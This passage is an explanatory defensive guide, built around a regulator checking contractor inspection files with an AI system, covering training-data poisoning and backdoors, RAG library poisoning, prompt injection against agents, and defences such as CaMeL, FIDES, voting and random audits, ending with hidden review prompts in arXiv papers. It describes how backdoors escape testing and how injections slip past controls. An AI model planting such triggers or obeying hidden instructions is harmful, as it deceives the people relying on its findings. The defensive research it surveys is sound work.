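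An official would notice gibberish, so this backdoor would be of little use to someone who wants a cracked valve left off a list. The team chose it because they could measure it during training. They also tried two subtler backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. For the harmful requests, this held even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

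Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the web text survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that attackers struggle more to get documents into the training set than to write enough of them.

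### Why screening can miss poison

Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that harmful training data can pass developers' screening. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that poisoned data with no effect on its own can start to work once someone adds clean data.

Researchers told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or none. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

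This experiment relies on an odd effect in which a model picks up a trait from another copy of itself through unrelated data. But the same thing happened in an image classifier that did not learn from a copy of itself. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training, the classifier called 9.8% of other patched digits a 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

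Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the trigger (the name Michael) always appears together with the task (continuing a list of numbers), so training can't determine which of them goes with German. It tends to link German to the task, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the task without German, and this leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is:

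L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 76%.

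Something similar could happen with inspection records. If one contractor's reports had passed badly worn valves, a model fine-tuned on them alone might show no bias. But a model trained on a mixture of those reports and thousands of honest ones from other contractors could learn to pass valves whenever the first contractor's letterhead appears. Testing each contractor's data separately would miss this. The developer should test the model trained on the full mixture, including on cracked valves under every contractor's letterhead. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing distinguishing features such as letterheads before mixing the data, though they haven't tested this.

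The experiments used two small language models and a very small classifier, so the effect may be weaker in large models. The effect also depended on clean data that resembled the poison. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

### Snapshots, signatures and admission checks

Some large datasets are just lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents later. By then, somebody else may own the address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that buying $60 worth of expired web domains would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of a well-known image dataset. Publishers can guard against this by listing a hash for every item, so that developers can reject anything that has changed. This check also rejects harmless changes, such as a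 picture that a website has compressed again.

A fixed snapshot avoids the problem of changing pages, but it preserves whatever was there at the time. Wikipedia's editors may undo a malicious edit within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do will still contain the edit, and checking the snapshot's hash won't reveal it. Publishers can reduce this risk by leaving out recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

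The publisher can then combine the hashes into one root, as the regulator did for the delivery, and sign it with a version number and date. If a developer names the signed version it used, a checker can compare the developer's copy with that version. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US agencies including the NSA and the FBI and from partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends hashes for stored data and digital signatures on every revision. It also advises buyers to consider asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data. A supplier that had never looked for compromised data could truthfully certify that it knew of none, so the regulator should ask which searches the supplier ran.

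Records like these are useful only if somebody checks them before using a model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate" that every dataset and model must pass before an organisation trains with it or puts it into service. The supplier provides two sets of signed statements, tied to the hash of the exact file:

- Training claims list the datasets and their versions, the code, the software environment, the main settings and the hashes of the results.
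- Release claims cover the file format, any code included with the model, the results of security scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs.

The gate checks the signatures, scans the file, and then allows, quarantines or blocks it. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads a model from a public website. The model is unsigned, and its format can run hidden code when software opens it, so the gate quarantines it and records what is missing. Tan and colleagues haven't yet measured how well the gate works or how many harmless files it would hold up. They acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor, because a developer could poison its own model and then describe the data, code and settings accurately.

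### Proving which dataset a model used

Training data may be confidential. If the regulator's model learned from inspections of the company's rivals, the company can't expect to read them, but it may still want proof that the model learned from official records. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, offer a zero-knowledge method for this situation. It works roughly as follows:

1. An authority, such as the national inspection service, combines the dataset's hashes into one root and signs the root with a description of the data.
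2. The model's provider fine-tunes a base model on the dataset. For each layer of the model, it calculates how much every weight changed, ΔW.
3. The provider publishes commitments to the signature, the description and the changes. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, like a sealed envelope.
4. The provider derives a list of numbers, v, from the secret random values that seal the signature and description. It multiplies each weight change by the matching number and adds up the results: B = ΔW₁v₁ + ΔW₂v₂ + …
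5. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that the signature is valid, that it calculated ΔW and B correctly, and that the proof belongs to this question and answer.

The company could check the proof without seeing any inspection records or model weights. Namazi and colleagues report that generating a proof takes less than a second. They tried the method on an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 800 medical questions.

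Namazi and colleagues also claim that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the dataset. The equations seem to prove less, because none of the steps compares the weight changes with those that training on the dataset would have produced. Proving every training step would make that comparison, but they avoid this because of the computation required. A dishonest provider that held the signed dataset could apparently train on something else, calculate B from the resulting changes and still produce a valid proof. Training inside secure hardware that attests to the hashes of both the data and the finished weights would provide stronger evidence.

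The method also assumes that the authority is honest, and the proof starts from the base model. It would therefore not reveal poison in a dataset the authority had signed, or 250 poisoned web pages in the base model's training data.

### The library of past inspections

The regulator's system gives the model similar cases from the library along with each new photograph, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) points out that an attacker who can add entries to such a library doesn't need to change the model. In an experiment called PoisonedRAG, planting five texts per question changed over 90% of answers, even in a collection of millions.

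Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, applies signed credentials to such libraries. Each document comes with its hash, source and date, all covered by the source's signature. Software removes hidden text before computing the hash, and blocks any document in which hidden text makes up more than 20%. It also gives each source a trust score, from 1.0 for official legal texts to 0.1 for unsigned material, and ranks documents by:

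score = similarity to the question × trust

An unsigned document with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.09, while an official text with a similarity of 0.7 would score 0.7.

Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages with 200 questions. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and content checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
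| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | – | – | 17.5% |

Signatures made no difference against insiders, because an inspector can sign a false report. The content checks caught these attacks by comparing each new document with those already in the library and flagging it if it contradicted trusted sources or no other document supported it. But a genuine change in safety rules also contradicts older documents, so a person would have to review flagged documents.

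The content checks also failed when the insider changed single numbers in documents already in the library, because the software examined only new documents. Patil proposes storing a hash of every document and requiring a new signature for any change. The regulator can do this by hashing and timestamping its library in the same way as the delivery. It should review the contents first, because the checks became less reliable when the library was already poisoned. With 5% of the documents poisoned at the start, 5.7% of attacks succeeded, and with 10% poisoned, about 13% did.

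The test was small, and Patil simulated the digital signatures. One of the formal results also looks doubtful. Under it, if a share p of the library has valid signatures, an outsider's success rate is at most (1 − p) times the rate without the defence. With 90% signed, a 13% success rate would fall to at most 1.3%. But if five planted texts can be enough, an attacker could put all five in the unsigned 10% and succeed almost as often. It would be safer to admit no unsigned documents.

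Some systems also store summaries of their documents, and poisoned content can survive in those summaries. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes tests on a system that extracts descriptions of things and their relationships from building regulations. A filter excluded the text of any document whose hash was not on an approved list, but it did not exclude descriptions the system had already extracted from that document. When the researchers added a genuine amendment without putting its hash on the list, its wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 measurable cases. Wording from a poisoned document could reach the model in the same way. The regulator should therefore check documents before its software indexes them, and rebuild the index after removing one.

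### Guarantees by voting

Signatures and content checks can't guarantee that no poison remains. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to guarantee an answer even if some does. Applied to a collection of inspection reports, the method has three steps:

1. Software computes a hash of each report and uses it to assign the report to one of 250 parts. Adding a report doesn't move any of the others.
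2. The developer trains a separate model on each part, with fixed random settings so that the same data always give the same model.
3. All 250 models judge the valve, and the verdict with the most votes wins.

Each poisoned report can affect only one model. At worst, it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If 160 models vote "cracked" and 90 vote "sound", the number of poisoned reports needed to close the gap is:

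(160 − 90) / 2 = 35

"Cracked" still wins with 34 poisoned reports, whatever the attacker writes in them, but 35 could tie the vote at 125 each, and the result would then depend on the rule for ties. Conversely, if the regulator gets this vote from a collection that contains at most 34 added reports, it would have got the same answer without them.

This is far below the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents would require a winning margin of more than 500 votes, which is impossible with fewer than 501 models. In practice, voting might give more protection than is guaranteed. If the 250 documents were spread evenly, each part would contain only one, and in the study even 100 were too few to plant a backdoor reliably. If each model needed 250, an attacker would have to plant 8,750 to change 35 votes. A certificate should not include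 that figure, though, because other attacks may need far fewer documents per model.

Accuracy falls because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy was about 70% with the data split into 50 parts and 56% with 250, while a single model trained on all the photographs can exceed 90%. The loss would be severe for language models. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 250 parts leaves about a billion for each. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 52 million parameters, which could hardly analyse an inspection report.

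The method is more realistic for a small classifier for photographs of valves. The developer could also start all 250 models from one large base model and divide only the fine-tuning data, which should preserve more accuracy. The guarantee would then cover the inspection records but not the base model, and a backdoor there could change all 250 votes at once.

### Voting on retrieved passages

Voting can also protect answers that rely on a library, without any new training. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. If the system finds ten past inspections of similar valves, and the model answers "replace" from eight of them and "keep" from two, two poisoned entries could not have decided the result. In Patil's tests, at most 0.5% of attacks succeeded against a simulated version of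 RobustRAG.

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) points out that the method works only if honest passages outnumber poisoned ones among those retrieved. The share of poisoned passages in the whole library doesn't matter. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that a layered defence cut successful attacks from 79% to 1% when the attacker didn't know about it, but that defence has the same limitation. Someone who plants six entries that closely resemble the new case could supply six of the ten passages. The regulator can make this harder by retrieving at most one entry from each contractor, so that a contractor gets one vote however many reports it has planted.

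Answering from one passage at a time also prevents the model from combining information across passages. It couldn't notice that a valve passed in 2022 and failed in 2024 if the two results are in separate reports. With ten passages per file, it also takes ten model calls instead of one, or 12,000 for the 1,200 files. *DenialRAG* (2026) notes that such defences all act after the planted entries are in the collection, so the regulator still has to find and remove them.

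### Backdoors that no test can find

The regulator can't rule out every backdoor by testing the finished model, however thoroughly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their first construction, a dishonest developer adds a hidden step to the model that checks whether certain tiny details of a photograph form a valid digital signature of the rest. If they do, the model answers "sound". Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest version.

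The developer can use the secret key to make these details for any photograph. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find a photograph on which the two versions differ. The proof therefore requires only that secure digital signatures exist. It applies to any model, provided the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. Someone who examined the model's internal structure might find the extra step.

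In a second construction, the developer changes only the random numbers chosen at the start of training, and nobody can efficiently distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with access to all its weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain simple kinds of model, but not for large language models, and their proof assumes that a problem related to lattices is hard.

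Later work has extended the result and found partial defences. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into the type of network that language models use. They designed the backdoors so that a defender can't trigger them, even with access to the weights. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proved that a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives, for any class of models that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, provided the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, recognising triggers is impossible for programs in general.

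Another reply is to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give methods for this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The idea is easiest to see if the correct answers follow a simple linear rule, f. Instead of asking the model about a suspicious input x, the defender picks a random r and asks about x + r and r separately:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Neither question is likely to contain the trigger, so the model answers both normally, and the difference between its two answers is the correct answer for x. The method works only if the correct answers follow a rule of this kind, and there is no reason to think that they do for cracks in valves.

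All these proofs assume that a dishonest developer builds the model. They don't show that someone could plant such a backdoor by publishing 250 web pages, and like the theorem on filtering prompts, they don't show that any particular model has one. But the regulator can't use tests alone to certify that its model has no backdoor. It can record who built the model, which signed datasets they used and which triggers its staff tested. The company could exploit a backdoor of the first kind only with help from whoever holds the secret key, so the regulator should also ask whether the developer has any dealings with the company.

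## Limiting what an undetected alteration can change

No screening method can prove that the 1,200 files contain nothing that steers the model, but the regulator can limit the harm from a missed alteration. If its model reads all 1,000 PDFs in one request and writes a free-form report, one line in a contractor's invoice could distort every finding. If the model reads each PDF separately and can answer only "cracked", "sound" or "unclear" about each valve, the same line can distort only the answers taken from that invoice.

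### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

An injection can do the most damage when the model that reads a file can also send messages, delete records or start new searches. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing this work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and uses the tools but never sees the contents of the files. A quarantined model reads the files but has no tools.

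CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, adds a check on the data that passes between them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example about email. Suppose an official asks the regulator's system to find the contractor's address in inspection report 417 and send the contractor a question about valve 12. CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

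1. The privileged model sees only the official's request. It writes a short program that opens the report, asks the quarantined model for the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, gives the report to the quarantined model, which can return only an email address.
3. The interpreter records that the address came from report 417, so the address is untrusted. Anything the program derives from it is untrusted too.
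4. Before sending the message, the interpreter applies a policy. If the address isn't on an approved list, it asks the official for permission.

An injection in the report could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it couldn't add a step to the program or skip the policy. CaMeL's developers say that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and people who receive too many permission requests start granting them without reading them.

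FIDES, from Microsoft, plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the process:

1. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and lists who may read it.
2. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it and shows the planning model only a variable name. Trusted parts stay visible.
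3. If the planner needs something from the hidden text, it asks a quarantined model. It can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list.
4. If the planner reads the hidden text itself, the software treats everything it does afterwards as untrusted.
5. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the software checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data could have influenced it.

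A policy can allow the planner to act on a yes-or-no answer because the answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction. A choice between "cracked", "sound" and "unclear" carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents. They counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent and none on FIDES with its policies enabled. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed when nobody was attacking.

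| Type of task | Unprotected agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 47.6% |

CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report that an agent using CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks and no attacks succeeded, while an unprotected agent completed 83.0% of tasks and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. They took CaMeL's figures from published results because they couldn't fully reproduce them. They also found that a simple filter stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, and concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Weak attacks are more reason to doubt the filter than CaMeL, because CaMeL's protection against added actions comes from its design rather than from a record of catching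 attacks.

The lost usefulness matters less to the regulator than to someone who wants a general assistant. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the regulator never wants its system to do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, covers a paper whose designs all deliberately prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. The regulator can accept that restriction because it has only one task, which it repeats 1,000 times.

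CaMeL also reduces task completion less for newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark about industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

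In all the remaining attacks, one agent copied text from an untrusted source into its request to another agent, which then treated the text as a trusted instruction. The regulator could create the same weakness by letting an agent that reads PDFs pass its summaries to an agent that writes to contractors. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents send data separately from instructions, no attack succeeded, but the share of completed equipment tasks fell by a further 3.2 points. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests reducing such losses by giving sensitive tools only to certain agents.

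### A file can still distort its own summary

Like signed prompts, these designs block forbidden actions but not omissions. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could contain an instruction that makes its own summary empty. FIDES might then deliver the empty summary to the correct recipient. Their count of zero successful attacks also excludes some that AgentDojo had counted as successful, including ones that changed text without changing the agent's actions.

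Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish between control flow (which actions run and in what order) and data flow (the values those actions use). They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could no longer add actions to the plan, but they could still use a fake cookie notice to make the agent follow a branch already in the plan.

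CaMeL may even label an omission as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a known weakness in how its interpreter tracks data when a program skips a line. Suppose the program starts with an empty list and adds valve 12 only if the quarantined model outputs "cracked". If an altered report makes the model output "sound", the program skips that line, and the list can keep its trusted label even though the report determined its contents.

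Restricting what a model can answer helps, but false data can still get through. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested defences for browser agents on the assumption that an attacker could dictate a model's answer whenever it read untrusted content. One earlier design let the quarantined model, which reads that content, return only values such as a whole number or a choice from a list. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks still succeeded, because the agent acted on false values. SPIDES, their own design, blocked every attack and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of harmless tasks, depending on the model. It needed an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task. But it can still show the user a false answer from the quarantined model.

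### Replacing the report with a form

For each PDF, the regulator can have a quarantined model fill in a form with a valve number from the regulator's own list, one of the three conditions, and a page number. A yes-or-no field can flag any other safety concern for an official to read about. The form has no free-text field, which also protects the officials. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a summary can repeat a hidden instruction, such as a request to forward a file, to a person who then follows it.

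Ordinary code outside the model should reject any form that breaks the rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of stopping a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. The study was done by a company that sells AI testing. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A fixed rule in separate code, which blocked any answer containing text from those instructions, did not fail in any of 15,000 attacks. The regulator's code can enforce the form just as strictly, but it can't check whether an answer of "sound" is true.

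The code then combines the forms. If any file reports a valve as cracked, the valve stays on the list until an official removes it. An altered invoice therefore can't cancel the finding from report 417, and anyone who wants to hide the crack has to alter every file that reports it. An attacker could still add false defects, but an official can check each one against the page that the form cites.

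### Leaving files out

Some questions require several files at once, such as whether the company repaired its valves on schedule. The regulator can test how much such an answer depends on any one file by repeating the analysis without it:

effect of file i = answer from all files − answer from all files except i

Leaving out one PDF at a time takes 1,000 extra runs of 999 files each, or 999,000 file readings. If the PDFs came from 40 contractors, leaving out one contractor at a time would take 39,000 file readings. Because results vary between identical runs, staff should repeat the comparison before concluding anything from a small change. A large change may simply mean that the file was the best evidence.

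A result that doesn't change when one file is removed may still depend on what that file contains. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sightline* that if two interchangeable copies of some content are present, removing either one has no effect, even if the content determined the answer. A contractor who puts the same injection in 15 invoices would therefore pass a test that removes one invoice at a time. Removing all of that contractor's files together would reveal the effect, unless another contractor's files contained the same text.

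Xu and colleagues also tested the method of removing one input at a time when inputs contained duplicated content. It ranked an input that had affected the answer above one that hadn't in 54.0% to 68.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own tool, Sightline, did so in at least 99.0% of cases.

Sightline runs the recorded request and answer through a model once and measures attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. Models often attend to text without using it, so a classifier trained on labelled examples predicts which inputs influenced the answer. When Xu and colleagues set the tool to miss about 1% of real influences, it correctly ruled out 43.9% to 65.6% of the inputs that had no influence. Sightline can also analyse answers from a closed commercial model by running them through an open one.

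The regulator could use such a tool to list the files behind each finding. If the finding on valve 12 depended on an invoice for office furniture, someone should read the invoice. The 1% is an average over requests like those the researchers used to set the threshold, so it doesn't apply to a file designed to evade Sightline.

### Using other models and converters

The regulator can also repeat the analysis with a model from another company and a different conversion program. If the two results agree, they are less likely to come from a quirk of one model or converter, but agreement is weaker evidence if the two setups tend to make the same errors.

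Suppose an injection fools each of two models 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, it would fool both 0.25% of the time. But if the second model fails in half the cases where the first does, the injection fools both 2.5% of the time, so adding the second model only halves the risk.

Different models can fail together for several reasons. An instruction written in plain English can work on more than one model, and developers train their models on much of the same text. Models that share a converter are also exposed to the same conversion mistakes, so one of the two runs should use page images instead of converted text.

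Attacks on images may transfer less easily between models. Foerster and colleagues cite evidence that an image designed to fool one model often fails against a very different one, but their own attack got past a second model meant to catch it. They altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the first model gave a plausible explanation and a location that matched its task. The second model reviewed that answer alongside the screenshot and accepted it. The regulator's second model should therefore fill in its own form without seeing the first model's answers. If the forms differ, code can keep the more serious verdict and send the file to an official.

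### Checking a random sample

The engineer has already judged all 200 photographs, but nobody has read all 1,000 PDFs. Officials could read a random sample in full, fill in the same form by hand, and compare their answers with the model's. They would also look for text addressed to an AI system and compare each page with the text the model received.

The regulator must fix the evidence before anyone knows which files the officials will check. Otherwise a dishonest insider could correct those files and leave the rest. The draw could work like this:

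1. The regulator timestamps the root of the file hashes and the final hash of the log, which covers the model's answers.
2. It agrees with the company to use the winning numbers of a particular lottery draw that hasn't taken place yet.
3. After the draw, software hashes the winning numbers together with the root and each PDF's number on the intake list.
4. Officials check the 300 PDFs with the lowest results.

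The company can repeat the calculation and confirm that the regulator didn't choose the sample.

Suppose the officials find nothing wrong in the 300. If K of the 1,000 PDFs are altered, the chance that all K are among the 700 unchecked files is:

(700/1,000) × (699/999) × (698/998) × …, with K factors in all

The chance that the sample contains no altered files is 5.7% if eight files are altered and 4.0% if nine are. If nine or more were altered, the regulator would have found at least one at least 96% of the time, so the regulator can say with 95% confidence that at most eight are altered. Eight is the largest number that the clean sample doesn't rule out at that level, not the probable number of altered files.

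The limit covers only alterations that the officials would recognise. If they notice half of the altered files they read, a clean sample of 300 allows for up to 18 altered files. If they can't recognise an alteration at all, such as a coded phrase that triggers a backdoor, the sample sets no limit on it.

An attacker who knows the whole procedure still can't influence the draw. Better wording may get an injection past a detector, but every file has the same 30% chance of selection whatever it contains. The attacker's best response is to alter fewer files. A sample of 300 misses a single altered file 70% of the time, and that file may be enough if it is the only report of a crack in a critical valve.

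### How many files to check

The sample size should therefore depend on how many altered files it would take to change the regulator's decision. The table shows how many PDFs officials must check to have a 95% chance of checking at least one altered file, and how long that takes at ten minutes per file.

| Altered files needed to change the decision | PDFs to check | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 158 |
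| 2 | 777 | 130 |
| 5 | 450 | 75 |
| 10 | 258 | 43 |
| 20 | 138 | 23 |
| 50 | 57 | 10 |

Most deliveries contain both critical and routine files, so one sample size rarely suits them all. Suppose 120 PDFs in a delivery of 1,000 files concern valves whose failure could kill someone, and hiding a crack in any one of those valves could change the decision. Officials should read all 120. If at least ten of the other 880 files would have to be altered to change the decision, a random sample of 227 of those is enough. The total is 347 files, or about 58 hours of work.

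This depends on sorting the files correctly. If the AI system decides which PDFs are critical, an injection in report 417 could make it classify that report as routine, which would cut the chance that a person checks it from 100% to about 26%. An official should do the sorting, by comparing each PDF's opening page with the regulator's register of critical valves. At 20 seconds per file, that takes less than six hours. Any file whose subject isn't clear from the opening page should go in the critical group.

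## Investigating after the fact and wording the certificate

These checks work best when somebody plans them before the files arrive, but doubts often come later. Suppose the regulator had loaded the company's files into its AI system in January without hashing them, and the system had listed 45 defects in February. In September the company appeals, and its lawyers ask how the regulator knows that nobody tampered with the files. The answer depends mainly on what the regulator kept.

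### What the regulator kept

The regulator can investigate best if it kept the original files and the exact inputs, meaning the converted text and images, the prompt and the model version. Staff can then compare each page with the text the model received, screen that text with current tools, and rerun the analysis without any suspicious passages.

Investigators can also check the inputs against the files to see whether the model missed any. Since nobody timestamped the inputs, the company has only the operator's word that they are genuine. The provider's bill is a useful independent check because providers usually charge by the token. If the stored inputs come to nine million tokens and the bill covers six million, part of the delivery probably never reached the model. The provider may also have its own copies of the requests, though it may delete them after a few weeks.

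For the integrity claim, the regulator needs copies that it hasn't controlled since January, and the company should have some. If the two copies of inspection report 417 match bit for bit, neither side has changed the report since delivery, unless both made the same change, which is unlikely when they are opponents in a lawsuit. If the copies differ, the comparison doesn't show who changed the report, but a backup or the contractor's own copy might. The regulator can still check signatures and camera credentials in the original files, although some may no longer validate.

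If the regulator kept only the original files, staff can scan those but can't see what the model received. They could repeat the conversion, but the provider may have replaced its software since February, as OpenAI apparently did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A harmless result in September therefore doesn't show that the February conversion was harmless. There is also little evidence that the model read every file. If the list of defects cites 310 of the 1,200 files, the model probably read at least part of those, but nobody can show that it read the other 890.

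In that position, the regulator would usually do better to rerun the analysis with proper precautions. If the new run finds the same 45 defects, the regulator can rely on it instead of defending the old one.

If the regulator kept only the output, it can't support any of the four claims. It could ask the company for the files again, but the company now knows which findings matter and could alter the files behind them. Contractors and customers have their own copies of what they wrote, so staff can check quotations in the output against those copies. If the output quotes report 417 as "sound" and the contractor's copy has "cracked", the error could have come from the company's file, the conversion or the model.

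| Claim | Files and model inputs kept | Only files kept | Only output kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Back to the date of the oldest matching outside copy | The same | No support |
| Provenance | From signatures and credentials in the files | The same | No support |
| Content | For files and inputs, but only for known techniques | For files only, and only for known techniques | No support |
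| Completeness | Fairly good if the inputs agree with the provider's bill | Weak, and only for files the output cites | No support |

### Late checks and checks that lose their value

A hash computed in September, even a signed one, can't show whether the file has changed since January. The "last modified" date can't show this either, because anyone can change it. Only an older copy can extend the integrity claim to an earlier date. If another firm has held a backup since 3 March and it matches the current file, the claim can start on 3 March.

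A scan covers only the tampering techniques its developers knew about. The certificate should therefore give the scanner's version and the date of the scan. The regulator should also keep the files so staff can scan them again when researchers discover new techniques.

A certificate can also lose value after somebody signs it. Suppose the regulator had relied on a Pixel phone's camera credential for a photograph in June 2026. In August a researcher showed that a compromised Pixel would sign any image. A timestamp from June wouldn't restore confidence in the photograph, because somebody could have found and used a similar flaw before the researcher published. Timestamps help more with a weakened key, because they can show that a signature dates from before anyone could forge it.

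The regulator should record which keys, devices and programs each certificate depends on, so that when one of these fails, staff can find and amend the affected certificates.

### The hidden prompts of July 2025

Investigators can sometimes find hidden instructions to an AI system after the fact. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden text in their papers telling language models to write favourable reviews. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers give the papers to a language model, often against the rules. According to The Japan Times, Nikkei found the instructions, in white or extremely small type, in 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries. The papers were on arXiv, a public website where researchers post papers, usually before publication.

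Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search by typing phrases typical of such instructions into a search engine and limiting the results to arXiv. Lin found 18 papers with hidden instructions. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The instructions in the other three outlined the whole review, including which minor faults to mention.

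The search worked because the files were public and the authors made little effort to disguise the wording. A search engine indexes white text like any other text. Seven of the 18 papers contained the same sentence, which suggests to Lin that authors had copied it from one another. Anyone who found one of those papers could find the others by searching for that sentence.

The same search would have missed an instruction in unusual wording, in another language or inside an image. It would also have missed an altered result, which contains no instruction to find. Searches of four other preprint sites and of published papers on Google Scholar found nothing. Lin regards 18 as a lower bound, because authors could have hidden text in the version they sent for review and removed it before publishing. Conference submissions often aren't public, so outsiders couldn't search those.

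One author planned to withdraw their paper, while another defended the text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Elliott gave a similar reason for his "audit" before the Connecticut court barred him from filing electronically. Lin doubts the reviewer-trap excuse because a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, and these instructions all helped the author. Lin still calls the instructions a "questionable research practice", a term that describes the conduct without assuming a motive.

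Finding a hidden instruction also doesn't show that it worked. In Lin's tests, the hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. But other researchers Lin cites found that injected text could raise a paper's average score from 5.34 to 7.99.

The regulator can investigate in the same way. If staff find a hidden line in one invoice, they should search all 1,000 PDFs for the same words, then look through everything else that contractor wrote. If older versions of the invoice exist, comparing them can narrow down when somebody added the line. Seven of the papers Lin lists were second or third versions, and arXiv keeps the earlier ones, so those can be compared too.

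### Conferences that hide text themselves

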